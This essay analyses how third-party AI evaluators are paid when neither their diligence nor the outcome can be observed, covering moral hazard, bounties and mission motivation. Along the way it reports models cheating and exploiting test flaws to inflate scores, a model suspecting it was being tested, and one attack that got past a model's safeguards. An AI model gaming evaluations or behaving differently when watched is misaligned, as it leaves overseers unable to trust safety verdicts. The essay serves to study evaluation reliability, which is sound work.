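# Fixed fees and mission motivation when neither an AI evaluator's effort nor the outcome can be observed

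## What AI evaluators are hired to do and why their diligence is hard to see

An AI evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests and reports on the models or safety practices of an AI developer, a company that builds AI models. Most of this work concerns severe dangers from frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model could break into computer networks, deceive the people who run it, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and people outside the company use them to check its claims.

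Developers, donors and governments pay for AI evaluations. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as fees or as free use of its models. It added that some decline and that no payment depends on the results. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Governments also have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five large developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Commercial firms now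 do evaluations too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture alongside the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR, whose team now has access much like an employee's.

### From scope to report

Before an evaluation starts, the evaluator and the developer agree on which claim the evaluator will examine, what access the developer will give, and who may publish what. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different set-up: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Access also varies. To test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), the raw text of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers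 to a questionnaire. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts. A model that fails when asked once in plain words may succeed with a search tool, a place to keep notes and twenty more tries. The evaluator therefore sets a budget and builds a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and retries. These choices greatly affect the result. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in a test of computer intrusion from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance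 rose by up to 59 percent and was still climbing at the top of the range. METR found in 2024 that on some tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version, a result that *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites in its audit of academic papers about AI capabilities. An evaluator looking for danger also needs to see the model's best performance rather than its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can require manual help, for instance when a CAPTCHA stops a model for reasons unrelated to its ability.

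After the runs finish, someone has to check what happened in them, because a model working on a long task can take thousands of steps and the score records only whether it passed or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases of misleading scores, in which agents found the answers online, the scoring code had bugs, or models refused a task and so appeared unable to do it. They then read the logs of one benchmark, which simulates an airline's customer service desk. On a strict measure that requires success in five attempts out of five, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what the best agents could do. Reviewing the runs can also lower a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers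 threw out the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test.

Last, the evaluator writes a report, which the developer usually sees before anyone else. OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to get its written approval before they publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, and METR signed off on the final text. The principles OpenAI set out in September 2026 give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them ask for redactions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

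### Where effort can go missing

Diligence here means effort that is a burden to the evaluator but makes a test more likely to find a danger that exists. At nearly every step above, the evaluator can put in less effort without it showing in the final report.

If a model can complete a dangerous task once in fifty tries on average, an evaluator who runs ten tries will miss that ability about 82 percent of the time, and one who runs two hundred will miss it about 2 percent of the time. Weak prompts and a stock harness also hide abilities, because the model fails and the failure looks like inability. Unread transcripts can hide errors in either direction, making a model look more or less capable than it is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, reports that log analysis found benchmark examples in one agent's standard set-up after its evaluation was finished,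 so the score would have stood if nobody had checked the logs.

An evaluator can also save effort by not investigating odd results. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating, which was more frequent than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. An evaluator in more of a hurry could have kept the first number it got.

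None of this requires dishonesty, only a deadline or a hunch that the model is probably fine. A small test can still be careful. When METR (2026) quickly checked Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it stated that these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

A client can check a building inspector's work against a standard list, but AI evaluators have no such list for the dangers that matter most. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that the field has "no settled methods" for finding out whether a more capable model would work against the people in charge of it. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, she notes, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Even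 transcript reading rests largely on informal experiments and anecdote, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). If nobody can say what a thorough investigation includes, a client can't easily show that a given one fell short.

### Why "nothing found" looks the same either way

A reassuring verdict tends to be brief. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to two specific dangers. METR published details to support this, but a much worse investigation could have led to the same wording.

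Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a certain dangerous capability. When the capability is present, a careful evaluator finds it nine times out of ten and a careless one finds it once in ten. Neither raises false alarms. Out of a hundred models, the careful evaluator will report "no dangerous capability found" for 82 and the careless one for 98. Both usually report this, so a client who receives one such report learns almost nothing about which evaluator wrote it. But a report from the careful evaluator lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 2 percent, while one from the careless evaluator lowers it only to about 18 percent.

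Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general rule. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test procedure draws harmful behaviour out of a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so with an acceptable one. If $n$ independent runs of the procedure all come back clean, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

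In the invented example there are no false alarms, so $q_0$ is zero, and with a single run the factor is 0.1 for the careful evaluator and 0.9 for the careless one. Much of the benefit of diligence is a higher $q_1$, which the reader of a report usually doesn't know. An evaluator can estimate it with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and counting how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report the resulting rate. She argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without it.

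Rare behaviour makes the problem worse, even when everyone works hard. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, a test with 520 independent prompts will find no harmful answers only 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the same test will come back clean 95 percent of the time. Fixed sets of prompts are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures. But catastrophic failures may well be rare, and finding them then depends on the evaluator's skill at provoking them rather than on the number of prompts.

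A developer can't easily check how diligently an evaluator worked. It can count the tokens the evaluator used, since the model usually runs on the developer's own servers, but that measures computing rather than thought. It could also have someone repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, says that replication sometimes exposes variations in the prompts that the original team never tried, but that full replication takes substantial time and computing. Checking an evaluator properly comes close to hiring a second one, whose effort is just as hard to see.

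Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, along with their methods of analysis. If an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only a high-level judgment, she argues, hardly anyone can tell whether the investigation was a good one. Publishing the evidence lets outside scientists form their own view of the risk and of the evaluator, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring a friendly one. This seems right, and it would reveal much of the hidden effort, but Cotra acknowledges limits. Readers must still trust that the evaluator isn't lying, and METR's own report on a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Readers also can't tell from published evidence which useful experiments the evaluator didn't think to run.

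Developers also withhold some of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered, which is more than outsiders normally learn. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

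### Why later events seldom correct the verdict

Time exposes bad work in many professions. It does so much less here, at least for the worst dangers.

Catastrophes are rare even when the danger is real. If a dangerous model has one chance in a hundred of causing a disaster in its first year, about ninety-nine in a hundred such models will get through the year looking exactly like safe ones. A year without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence that an evaluator who cleared the model was right, or that one who raised the alarm was wrong. Safeguards make evaluators even harder to judge. If a developer responds to a warning about a dangerous capability by adding filters and monitoring, and no disaster follows, nobody can show whether the warning prevented one or was mistaken from the start.

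Models also change after they are tested. Developers adjust them and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion which was accurate at the time can mislead within days or weeks. Even a visible disaster a year later wouldn't prove that the evaluator had been careless, because it could fairly reply that it tested something else. The test result may also have been misleading from the start. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently after release. When Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that 52 percent of the relevant samples contained signs that it suspected a test.

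An evaluator's work is easier to check when the evaluator finds a problem, because others can often reproduce it. UK AISI's testers found a single method of attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and others can check that claim by trying the method. Ordinary failures also surface after release, because many people use the product. But clean verdicts about rare and severe harm are hard to check, and they are the verdicts people most want to rely on.

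### Hidden effort and hidden outcomes

Economists call the party that wants a job done and pays for it the principal, and the party that does the job the agent (a different sense from "AI agent"). Moral hazard is the problem that an agent can work less than agreed because its effort is hidden. An AI evaluator is an agent in this sense. Its principal is harder to identify, because the developer or a donor may pay, but the public also relies on the verdict, and a developer with a launch date may not mind much if a test finds little.

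People often confuse three situations that call for different contracts. In the first, effort is hidden but the outcome is visible. A sales manager can't watch a travelling salesman make his calls, but she can count the orders and pay a commission. Similarly, an AI developer can pay a bounty for each working attack on its safeguards, because it can test the attack itself.

Sometimes an employer can observe effort but not the outcome. It can't tell whether a night guard deterred a burglary, but a camera shows whether he walked his rounds, so it can pay him for those. Similarly, a client that orders an AI evaluation with a fixed set of prompts, a fixed budget and complete logs can confirm that it got the work it paid for. But a fixed procedure will only catch problems its designers anticipated.

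When an AI evaluator is hired to search open-endedly for rare and severe dangers, neither its effort nor the outcome can be observed. Paying for results fails because the results that matter may never appear. Supervision fails too, since so much of the work is judgment about which approach to try next, which strange transcript to pursue, and when to stop. For this case, contract theorists predict a flat fee, which stays the same whatever the evaluator finds and however hard it looks.

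## Why pay becomes a flat fee when no signal reveals effort

Economists derive the flat fee from a simple model of hidden effort. A client offers an evaluator a contract. If the evaluator accepts, it decides how hard to work, and the client never sees that decision. Afterwards there may be a signal, meaning anything that both parties can observe and write into a contract, such as a confirmed finding or a later accident. The client can tie pay only to signals.

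### Two constraints on the contract

Suppose the evaluator can do either diligent or routine work, and that diligence costs it an extra $c$ in time and trouble. Signal number $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ if the work is diligent and $r_i$ if it is routine, and the contract then pays $w_i$. Let $u(w)$ be how much the evaluator values pay of $w$, and $\bar u$ what it could get by doing something else. A client that wants diligence has to satisfy two constraints:

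$$\sum_i p_i\,u(w_i) - c \;\ge\; \bar u \qquad \text{(participation)}$$

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(w_i) - c \;\ge\; \sum_i r_i\,u(w_i) \qquad \text{(incentive)}$$

The participation constraint requires that the evaluator prefer taking the job to turning it down. The incentive constraint requires that, once it has taken the job, the evaluator do better by working diligently than by doing routine work. Both constraints arise in every problem of this kind (Rasmusen 2005, textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*), and the client looks for the lowest pay that satisfies them.

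The usual model also assumes that the evaluator is risk-averse, meaning that an extra \$10,000 matters less to it the more money it already has. Such an evaluator dislikes pay that depends on luck, so the client has to offer more on average to compensate. Varying the pay therefore costs the client money and is worthwhile only if it makes the evaluator work harder.

### The informativeness principle

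Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which signals justify that cost. Suppose a contract already depends on an outcome $x$, and the parties could also make it depend on a further signal $y$. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of $x$ and $y$, given effort $a$, splits into two factors:

$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a).$$

Effort appears only in the factor without $y$, so someone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$. Holmstrom proved the informativeness principle, which states that the client and the agent can both gain from adding $y$ to the contract if and only if the probability does not factor this way. He credits Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, with an independent proof that informative signals are worth using.

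The best contract follows a rule that is easy to read. With two levels of effort and a client who doesn't mind risk, it is

$$\frac{1}{u'(w_i)} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{r_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $u'$ is the value of one more dollar, $\lambda$ sets the general level of pay, and $\mu$ is larger when effort is harder to induce. If a signal is likelier after diligent work than after routine work, the bracket is positive and the evaluator gets a bonus. If the signal is likelier after routine work, the evaluator gets a penalty. If it is equally likely after both, pay stays at the general level. Holmstrom compares this to statistical inference, with bonuses and penalties in proportion to how strongly the evidence points towards or away from the agreed effort.

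Even a very noisy signal can help, because making pay depend slightly on it improves incentives and adds almost no risk. Holmstrom therefore concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. His conclusion assumes that obtaining the signal and writing it into the contract costs nothing, and his theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit.

A court must also be able to enforce the contract. In Rasmusen's example, a customer agrees to pay a barber \$50 if the haircut is especially good and \$10 otherwise, but no court can apply that clause. A client who is privately sure that an evaluator was sloppy has the same problem.

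### When nothing reveals effort

Now suppose that every available signal is equally likely under diligent and routine work, so that $p_i = r_i$ for each one. The two sums in the incentive constraint are then equal and cancel, which leaves

$$-c \ge 0.$$

Diligence takes effort, and when no signal reveals that effort, a bonus gives the evaluator no reason to make it. Even a larger bonus doesn't help, since a careless evaluator is exactly as likely to collect it. Paying according to the evaluator's own report doesn't help either if nobody can check it, because the evaluator would write whichever report paid best, whether or not it had done the work.

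The client can therefore get only routine work, and wants to pay as little as possible for it. Suppose the evaluator values pay at the square root of its dollar amount. A contract that pays \$90,000 or \$250,000 on the toss of a coin costs the client \$170,000 on average. The evaluator values this contract at 400, the average of 300 and 500. It values a certain \$160,000 equally, so the client saves an average of \$10,000 by paying that amount instead. The same holds for any risk-averse evaluator and any variation in pay (Jensen's inequality), so the cheapest contract is a flat fee just high enough for the evaluator to accept.

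Rasmusen considers a worse case, in which an agent who isn't rewarded for effort does nothing, so the client offers a wage of zero. Routine AI evaluations have some use, so the client pays a positive fee for them. But Rasmusen's conclusion still applies. If pay can't be tied to anything, careful contract design can't solve the problem, and the client has to rely on reputation, repeated dealings or the agent's morality.

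If an evaluator is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average pay, its effort doesn't change, because the derivation of $-c \ge 0$ doesn't assume risk aversion. But the case for a flat fee is weaker. Any contract with the same average pay would cost the client the same and get the same routine work, so the flat fee's only advantage is simplicity.

Risk neutrality matters much more when the client can see the outcome. In that case, Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, monitoring a risk-neutral agent adds nothing. The agent can pay the client a fixed sum and keep the entire payoff, so it bears every loss from its own carelessness and chooses the right effort unsupervised. For AI evaluation, this would mean making the evaluator pay for any harm it failed to prevent.

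### An example with numbers

In an invented case, diligent work costs an evaluator \$40,000 more than routine work. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a certain danger, which would cause \$10 million of harm if the evaluator missed it. If the danger is present, the evaluator finds it 80 percent of the time with diligent work and 30 percent of the time with routine work.

The chance that the danger exists and the evaluator finds it is 3 percent without diligence and 8 percent with it. Diligence therefore prevents an average of \$500,000 of harm (0.05 × \$10 million), more than twelve times its cost. But if nobody can confirm a finding or trace later harm to a missed danger, no contract can induce diligence. Raising the flat fee doesn't help, because the evaluator receives the same fee whether or not it is diligent.

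If the harm were visible, a risk-neutral evaluator could agree to pay \$10 million whenever it occurred, as in Harris and Raviv's solution. Diligent work misses the danger in 2 percent of all models, and routine work misses it in 7 percent. The evaluator would therefore expect to pay \$200,000 after diligent work and \$700,000 after routine work, and would spend \$40,000 to avoid the extra \$500,000. But this works only if the evaluator has \$10 million to pay and the harm comes to light in time and is clearly connected to the verdict.

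Payments due after a disaster can also be weak incentives. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an expert how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the expert gets paid only at the end of the quarter, the best answer is zero, since a bankrupt firm won't pay anyone. Lehmann applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes, after which a promised reward or threatened penalty may mean very little.

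### Bounties for findings

A finding that others have confirmed is a signal of effort, so the assumption that nothing reveals effort is too strong in this respect. In the example, diligent work produces a confirmed finding 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for routine work. If the client pays a bounty $B$ for each confirmed finding, diligence raises the evaluator's average income by $0.05\,B$. A risk-neutral evaluator will work diligently if this covers the extra \$40,000 cost of diligence, so a bounty of \$800,000 is enough.

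*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) explains why the client should pay for findings. Its model assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that the client can't fine the agent. The cheapest contract then pays only for the signal with the highest ratio of $p_i$ to $r_i$. A confirmed finding is about 2.7 times as likely from a diligent evaluator as from a routine one, while a clean report is slightly less likely from the diligent one.

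The bounty would cost the client \$64,000 on average. That is \$24,000 more than diligence costs the evaluator, because routine work would also sometimes earn the bounty. If there is a basic fee, the client can recover the \$24,000 by lowering it. Even without that saving, the client prevents \$500,000 of harm for \$64,000.

Now make the danger a hundred times rarer and the harm a hundred times greater.

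| | Common danger | Rare danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the danger | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm if the evaluator misses it | \$10 million | \$1 billion |
| Value of diligence | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |
| Chance of a finding after diligent work | 8% | 0.08% |
| Chance of a finding after routine work | 3% | 0.03% |
| Smallest bounty that induces diligence | \$800,000 | \$80 million |
| Average cost of the bounty | \$64,000 | \$64,000 |

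Diligence is worth exactly as much as before and the average cost of the bounty hasn't changed, but the bounty itself has grown to \$80 million. In general, if the danger exists with probability $d$ and diligence raises the chance of finding it from $h_r$ to $h_d$, the bounty must be at least

$$B = \frac{c}{d\,(h_d - h_r)},$$

which grows without limit as the danger becomes rarer.

A diligent evaluator would collect the \$80 million once in 1,250 evaluations, or about once every sixty years at twenty evaluations a year. A client and an evaluator who cared only about averages would accept those odds, but a risk-averse evaluator would place little value on such an unlikely payment and would want an even larger bounty. The evaluator would also have to believe that the client could and would pay for a finding that might stop the release of the client's own product. Bounties therefore suit common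 faults, such as ways around a model's safeguards, much better than rare catastrophic dangers.

A client could make up for the rarity of real dangers by planting some. If one evaluation in ten secretly used a model that the client had trained to have a dangerous capability, and evaluators found it at the same rates as before, a bounty of \$800,000 would again be enough, however rare the real danger was. But this only rewards evaluators for finding the kinds of danger that clients know how to plant, and it fails if evaluators can tell a planted danger from a real one.

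### The temptation to exaggerate

An evaluator can earn a bounty without being diligent. It can present an ambiguous transcript as proof, describe a mediocre ability as dangerous, or keep adjusting prompts until the model does something alarming that no real user would see. Confirmation will stop some of these claims. But if the bounty is \$800,000, an exaggerated claim with a 5 percent chance of passing is worth \$40,000, which is as much as diligence costs. If the bounty is \$80 million, a claim with a one in 2,000 chance of passing is worth the same amount.

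Exaggeration also makes findings less informative. Suppose that both diligent and routine evaluators can get a false finding accepted in a tenth of the cases where they find nothing real. Diligent evaluators then collect the bounty 17.2 percent of the time and routine ones 12.7 percent, so an accepted finding is only about 1.35 times as likely from a diligent evaluator. The bounty has to rise to about \$889,000, and its average cost rises from \$64,000 to about \$153,000, more than half of which pays for false findings.

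The client has the opposite temptation, since it can save the bounty and avoid bad publicity by rejecting a real finding. Paying extra for clean reports would be worse still, because an evaluator could earn the extra money by not looking for problems. A rule like OpenAI's, under which no payment depends on the results, removes one incentive for diligence but also a reason to slant the verdict. That seems a good trade when a finding is a matter of judgment, but less obviously so when it is an attack that anyone can replay.

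### Evidence about the work itself

A client can also have a reviewer check the evaluator's logs, and pay a bonus if the work looks careful. Harris and Raviv show that, under their assumptions, the best contract of this kind pays the agent according to an agreed schedule if the reviewer judges the work acceptable, and a lower fixed amount otherwise.

Suppose a reviewer approves 60 percent of diligent evaluations and 50 percent of routine ones. A \$400,000 bonus for approval would induce diligence, because being diligent would raise the evaluator's expected pay by \$40,000. The bonus doesn't grow as the danger gets rarer, so it is far more practical than an \$80 million bounty. But a diligent evaluator would earn it 60 percent of the time, at an average cost of \$240,000, which the client could offset only by cutting the basic fee. With a better reviewer, who approves 90 percent of diligent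 work and 30 percent of routine work, the bonus would fall to about \$67,000 and its average cost to \$60,000. The informativeness principle gives some value even to a poor review, but the quality of the review matters a great deal.

An informative signal can have no value in a contract. One reason, as Chaigneau and colleagues show, is that the agent's pay may already be as low as it can go. In one of their examples, a worker produces high output with probability 2/3 when working hard and 1/4 when not. A second signal distinguishes two kinds of low output, one of which is much stronger evidence of slacking. The client can't use this signal because the cheapest contract already pays nothing for low output and the worker can't owe money.

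The same thing can happen under a bounty for findings. Suppose the evaluator earns only the bounty, and the weaker of the two reviewers reads the logs behind clean reports. A diligent evaluator is about 1.14 times as likely as one that isn't diligent to produce a clean report that passes this review, and 2.7 times as likely to produce a confirmed finding. The client does best to pay only for findings, so the review doesn't change the payments, even though it is informative. With the better reviewer, the ratio for an approved clean report is about 2.8, so the client does better to pay for those instead.

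This result depends on the client being able to pay the required bounty, however large. Chaigneau and colleagues also consider a client with limited means, who can't put all the money on the outcome that best indicates effort and has to spread it over others. Evidence about those other outcomes can then be valuable again. An evaluation client who can't pay an \$80 million bounty faces the same limit, so log reviews are probably more useful for rare dangers than the simplest version of the model implies.

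Holmstrom's theorem in effect compares the desired effort only with slightly less effort, but an agent may be tempted to do something quite different. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) gives the example of an employee who could stay away from the office or come in and work on a pet project that is likely to fail. A record of office hours shows absence but not the pet project, so paying for hours is useless if the pet project is what tempts the employee. Paying an evaluator by the tokens it used would have the same flaw.

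The 2019 paper also describes a case in which a signal helps to distinguish good work from every alternative but still has no value. The worker has two equally tempting ways to slack, and each reading of the signal, combined with good output, is evidence against a different one. Moving pay from one reading to the other discourages one kind of slacking exactly as much as it encourages the other, so the client does best to ignore the signal. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such cases require an exact coincidence, which almost any small change in the numbers would remove. They also confirm that a completely uninformative signal never has value, so the flat-fee result doesn't depend on Holmstrom's narrower comparison.

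### Comparing two evaluators

If two evaluators test the same model separately, each one's report can serve as a signal about the other's work. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a way to use such signals and called it peer prediction. They were thinking of product reviews and academic refereeing, where there is often no verified truth to check a report against.

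Simply paying users for agreement doesn't work well. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85 percent of its users and a bad one 45 percent. A user who has a bad experience should still think there is about a 54 percent chance that the next user will have a good one. If she is paid for agreeing with the next user, she will report a good experience instead of her own.

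Peer prediction uses her report to calculate a forecast of what another user will report, and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment formula is a "proper scoring rule", which means that a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating her true beliefs. With the logarithmic version, the unhappy user scores −0.69 on average if she is honest and −0.75 if she pretends to be satisfied, so she does best to be honest, provided that the others are. Miller and colleagues also show that the method can induce effort. A rater who has examined the product gets a better forecast than one who guesses, so multiplying all the payments by a large enough number makes the work worthwhile.

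The proviso about the others is a serious weakness when nobody can confirm a finding directly and both evaluators usually report "nothing found". For the common danger in the example, two evaluators who work diligently and report honestly agree 96.8 percent of the time, while two who do no work and write "nothing found" always agree. The logarithmic rule doesn't fix this. If the forecasts are calculated on the assumption that both evaluators are diligent and honest, two such evaluators score about −0.12 each on average, and two idle ones about −0.02. The idle pair are paid more and avoid the work. Neither has a reason to change, because an evaluator who searched and found something would only disagree with the other.

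Economists call such a situation an equilibrium because nobody can gain by acting differently alone. To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random which reports to compare, after they are all in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern looks suspicious. Random matching makes it harder for two particular evaluators to collude, but it doesn't help if everyone in the field expects everyone else to write "nothing found".

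*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a slight change to peer prediction can make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium, including those in which the reports contain no information. However, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that such guarantees generally assume each rater sees only one piece of evidence. Students who grade essays can instead base their grades on length and the number of spelling mistakes, which take little effort to check. Gao and colleagues prove that when such cues exist, no general-purpose scheme that relies on the raters' reports alone can guarantee that honest effort is the best equilibrium for everyone. AI evaluators have many such cues. For example, two evaluators could both read the developer's own safety report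 and repeat its conclusion.

The usual peer prediction schemes assume that a rater sees either a "high" or a "low" signal, but real evidence comes in degrees. For example, a transcript may only hint at a dangerous ability. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that many schemes stop giving the right incentives when evidence is graded like this, because raters whose evidence is close to the dividing line may gain by misreporting it.

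Some experimental evidence is encouraging. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 participants, some of whom earned more the better they predicted the answers of a group of expert forecasters. These participants' own forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of participants with no such incentive. But in another experiment, cited by Gao and colleagues, raters settled on uninformative answers. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet adopt them in science, policy or business, because the evidence is weak and most of them are too complicated for participants to understand. Professional evaluators might understand them better than survey participants, but they would also be better at spotting the easy equilibrium.

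Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme, in which a trusted evaluator repeats a random selection of the work. The client pays raters for agreeing with the trusted report in those cases and pays a flat amount in all others. A rater's reward no longer depends on what other raters do, so they can't settle into an equilibrium where none of them makes an effort. For the schemes they examined, this also needs fewer trusted reports than combining the checks with peer prediction. It worked well over three years of student grading in a large class, where teaching assistants supplied the trusted grades. But as Miller and colleagues had noted, whoever rates the raters must also be motivated to make an effort.

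## How mission, duty and professional identity can replace incentive pay

When no signal reveals effort, no contract can make an evaluator diligent if pay is all it gets out of the work. But if it also gets some private satisfaction worth $m$ from doing diligent rather than routine work, the incentive constraint changes from $-c \ge 0$ to

$$m - c \ge 0,$$

and an evaluator on a flat fee will work carefully if the satisfaction outweighs the trouble. Economists have several accounts of where $m$ comes from. They differ on who has it and on what makes it disappear.

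### Adding a mission to the contract

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers such as doctors, judges and researchers, who care about their organisation's mission. A project either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the agent's effort $e$, which lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the agent's payoff by $e^2/2$, so each extra bit of effort is more of a burden than the last. Success is worth $\pi$ to the principal and, if the agent shares the mission, $\theta$ to the agent on top of any pay.

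The principal pays a fixed wage $w$ and adds a bonus $b$ if the project succeeds. The agent then chooses effort to maximise

$$e\,(b+\theta) + w - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = b + \theta.$$

A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of mission therefore have the same effect on effort, but the principal pays only for the bonus.

The principal expects to gain $(\pi - b)(b+\theta) - w$. The agent has no savings, so the principal can't push $w$ below some minimum and can't recover the cost of the bonus by cutting the wage. (Economists call this limited liability.) Raising the bonus increases effort, but the principal also pays the higher bonus for successes that would have happened anyway. The best compromise is

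$$b^* = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2} \quad\text{if } \theta < \pi, \qquad b^* = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

An agent who cares about success at least as much as the principal does gets no bonus. If the agent has good offers elsewhere, worth $\bar u$, the bonus needed to match them is $\sqrt{2(\bar u - w)} - \theta$, which is still lower for a more motivated agent.

Suppose that success is worth 0.5 to the principal and that outside offers are poor.

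| Agent's motivation $\theta$ | Best bonus | Effort with that bonus | Effort if no bonus is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Across these organisations, effort is highest where bonuses are lowest. Besley and Ghatak show that this is purely a selection effect. Principals offer larger bonuses to agents who care less about the mission, but any given agent works harder for a larger bonus.

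The last column applies to AI evaluators who search for rare dangers. Besley and Ghatak assume that both sides can see whether the project succeeded and can write this into the contract. If they can't, the bonus has to be zero and effort equals motivation alone, $e = \theta$. An agent with no motivation does nothing beyond what the principal can enforce.

The choice of staff also affects effort twice as much when no bonus is possible. Hiring someone whose $\theta$ is higher by 0.1 then raises effort by 0.1. When a bonus is possible, the same hire raises effort by only 0.05, because the principal also cuts the bonus.

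The mission can motivate an evaluator that never learns whether it succeeded. People buy life insurance knowing they won't be alive to see it pay out, and an evaluator can care whether a disaster happens without finding out whether its report prevented one. But this doesn't help with someone who works for the feeling of having succeeded, since finding no sign of a rare harm seldom provides that feeling.

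### Matching people to organisations

In this model, an evaluator's motivation depends on whether they share their group's mission. Suppose one evaluation group studies whether models could escape human control, and another studies whether chatbots harm their users. One researcher shares the first group's mission and another shares the second's. Each has a $\theta$ of 0.3 in the group whose mission they share and 0.1 in the other. If both start in the wrong group on a flat fee, each puts in effort of 0.1. Swapping them triples the effort in both groups without raising anyone's pay.

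Besley and Ghatak prove that every agent works for a principal of the same type in a stable labour market, meaning one where no principal and agent could both gain by leaving their current partners for each other. A pair of the same type produces more value to share, so it can always outbid a mismatched pair.

The proof assumes that everyone can see what everyone else cares about, but an applicant can simply claim to care. A modest fee provides a partial test. With no bonus, an agent's mission is worth $\theta^2/2$ to it after subtracting the cost of its effort, so it accepts the job if

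$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \ge \bar u.$$

If the alternative is worth 0.05, a fee of 0.01 attracts only people whose $\theta$ is above about 0.28, while a fee of 0.045 attracts everyone above 0.1. Raising the fee brings in more applicants but lowers their average motivation. Barigozzi and Burani, in *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, trace this result to Heyes (2005) and to Delfgaauw and Dur (2007). They also cite work by Handy and Katz on how low pay attracts managers who are more committed but less able. An AI evaluator that sets low pay to keep out uncommitted applicants may therefore hire people who try hard but still miss things.

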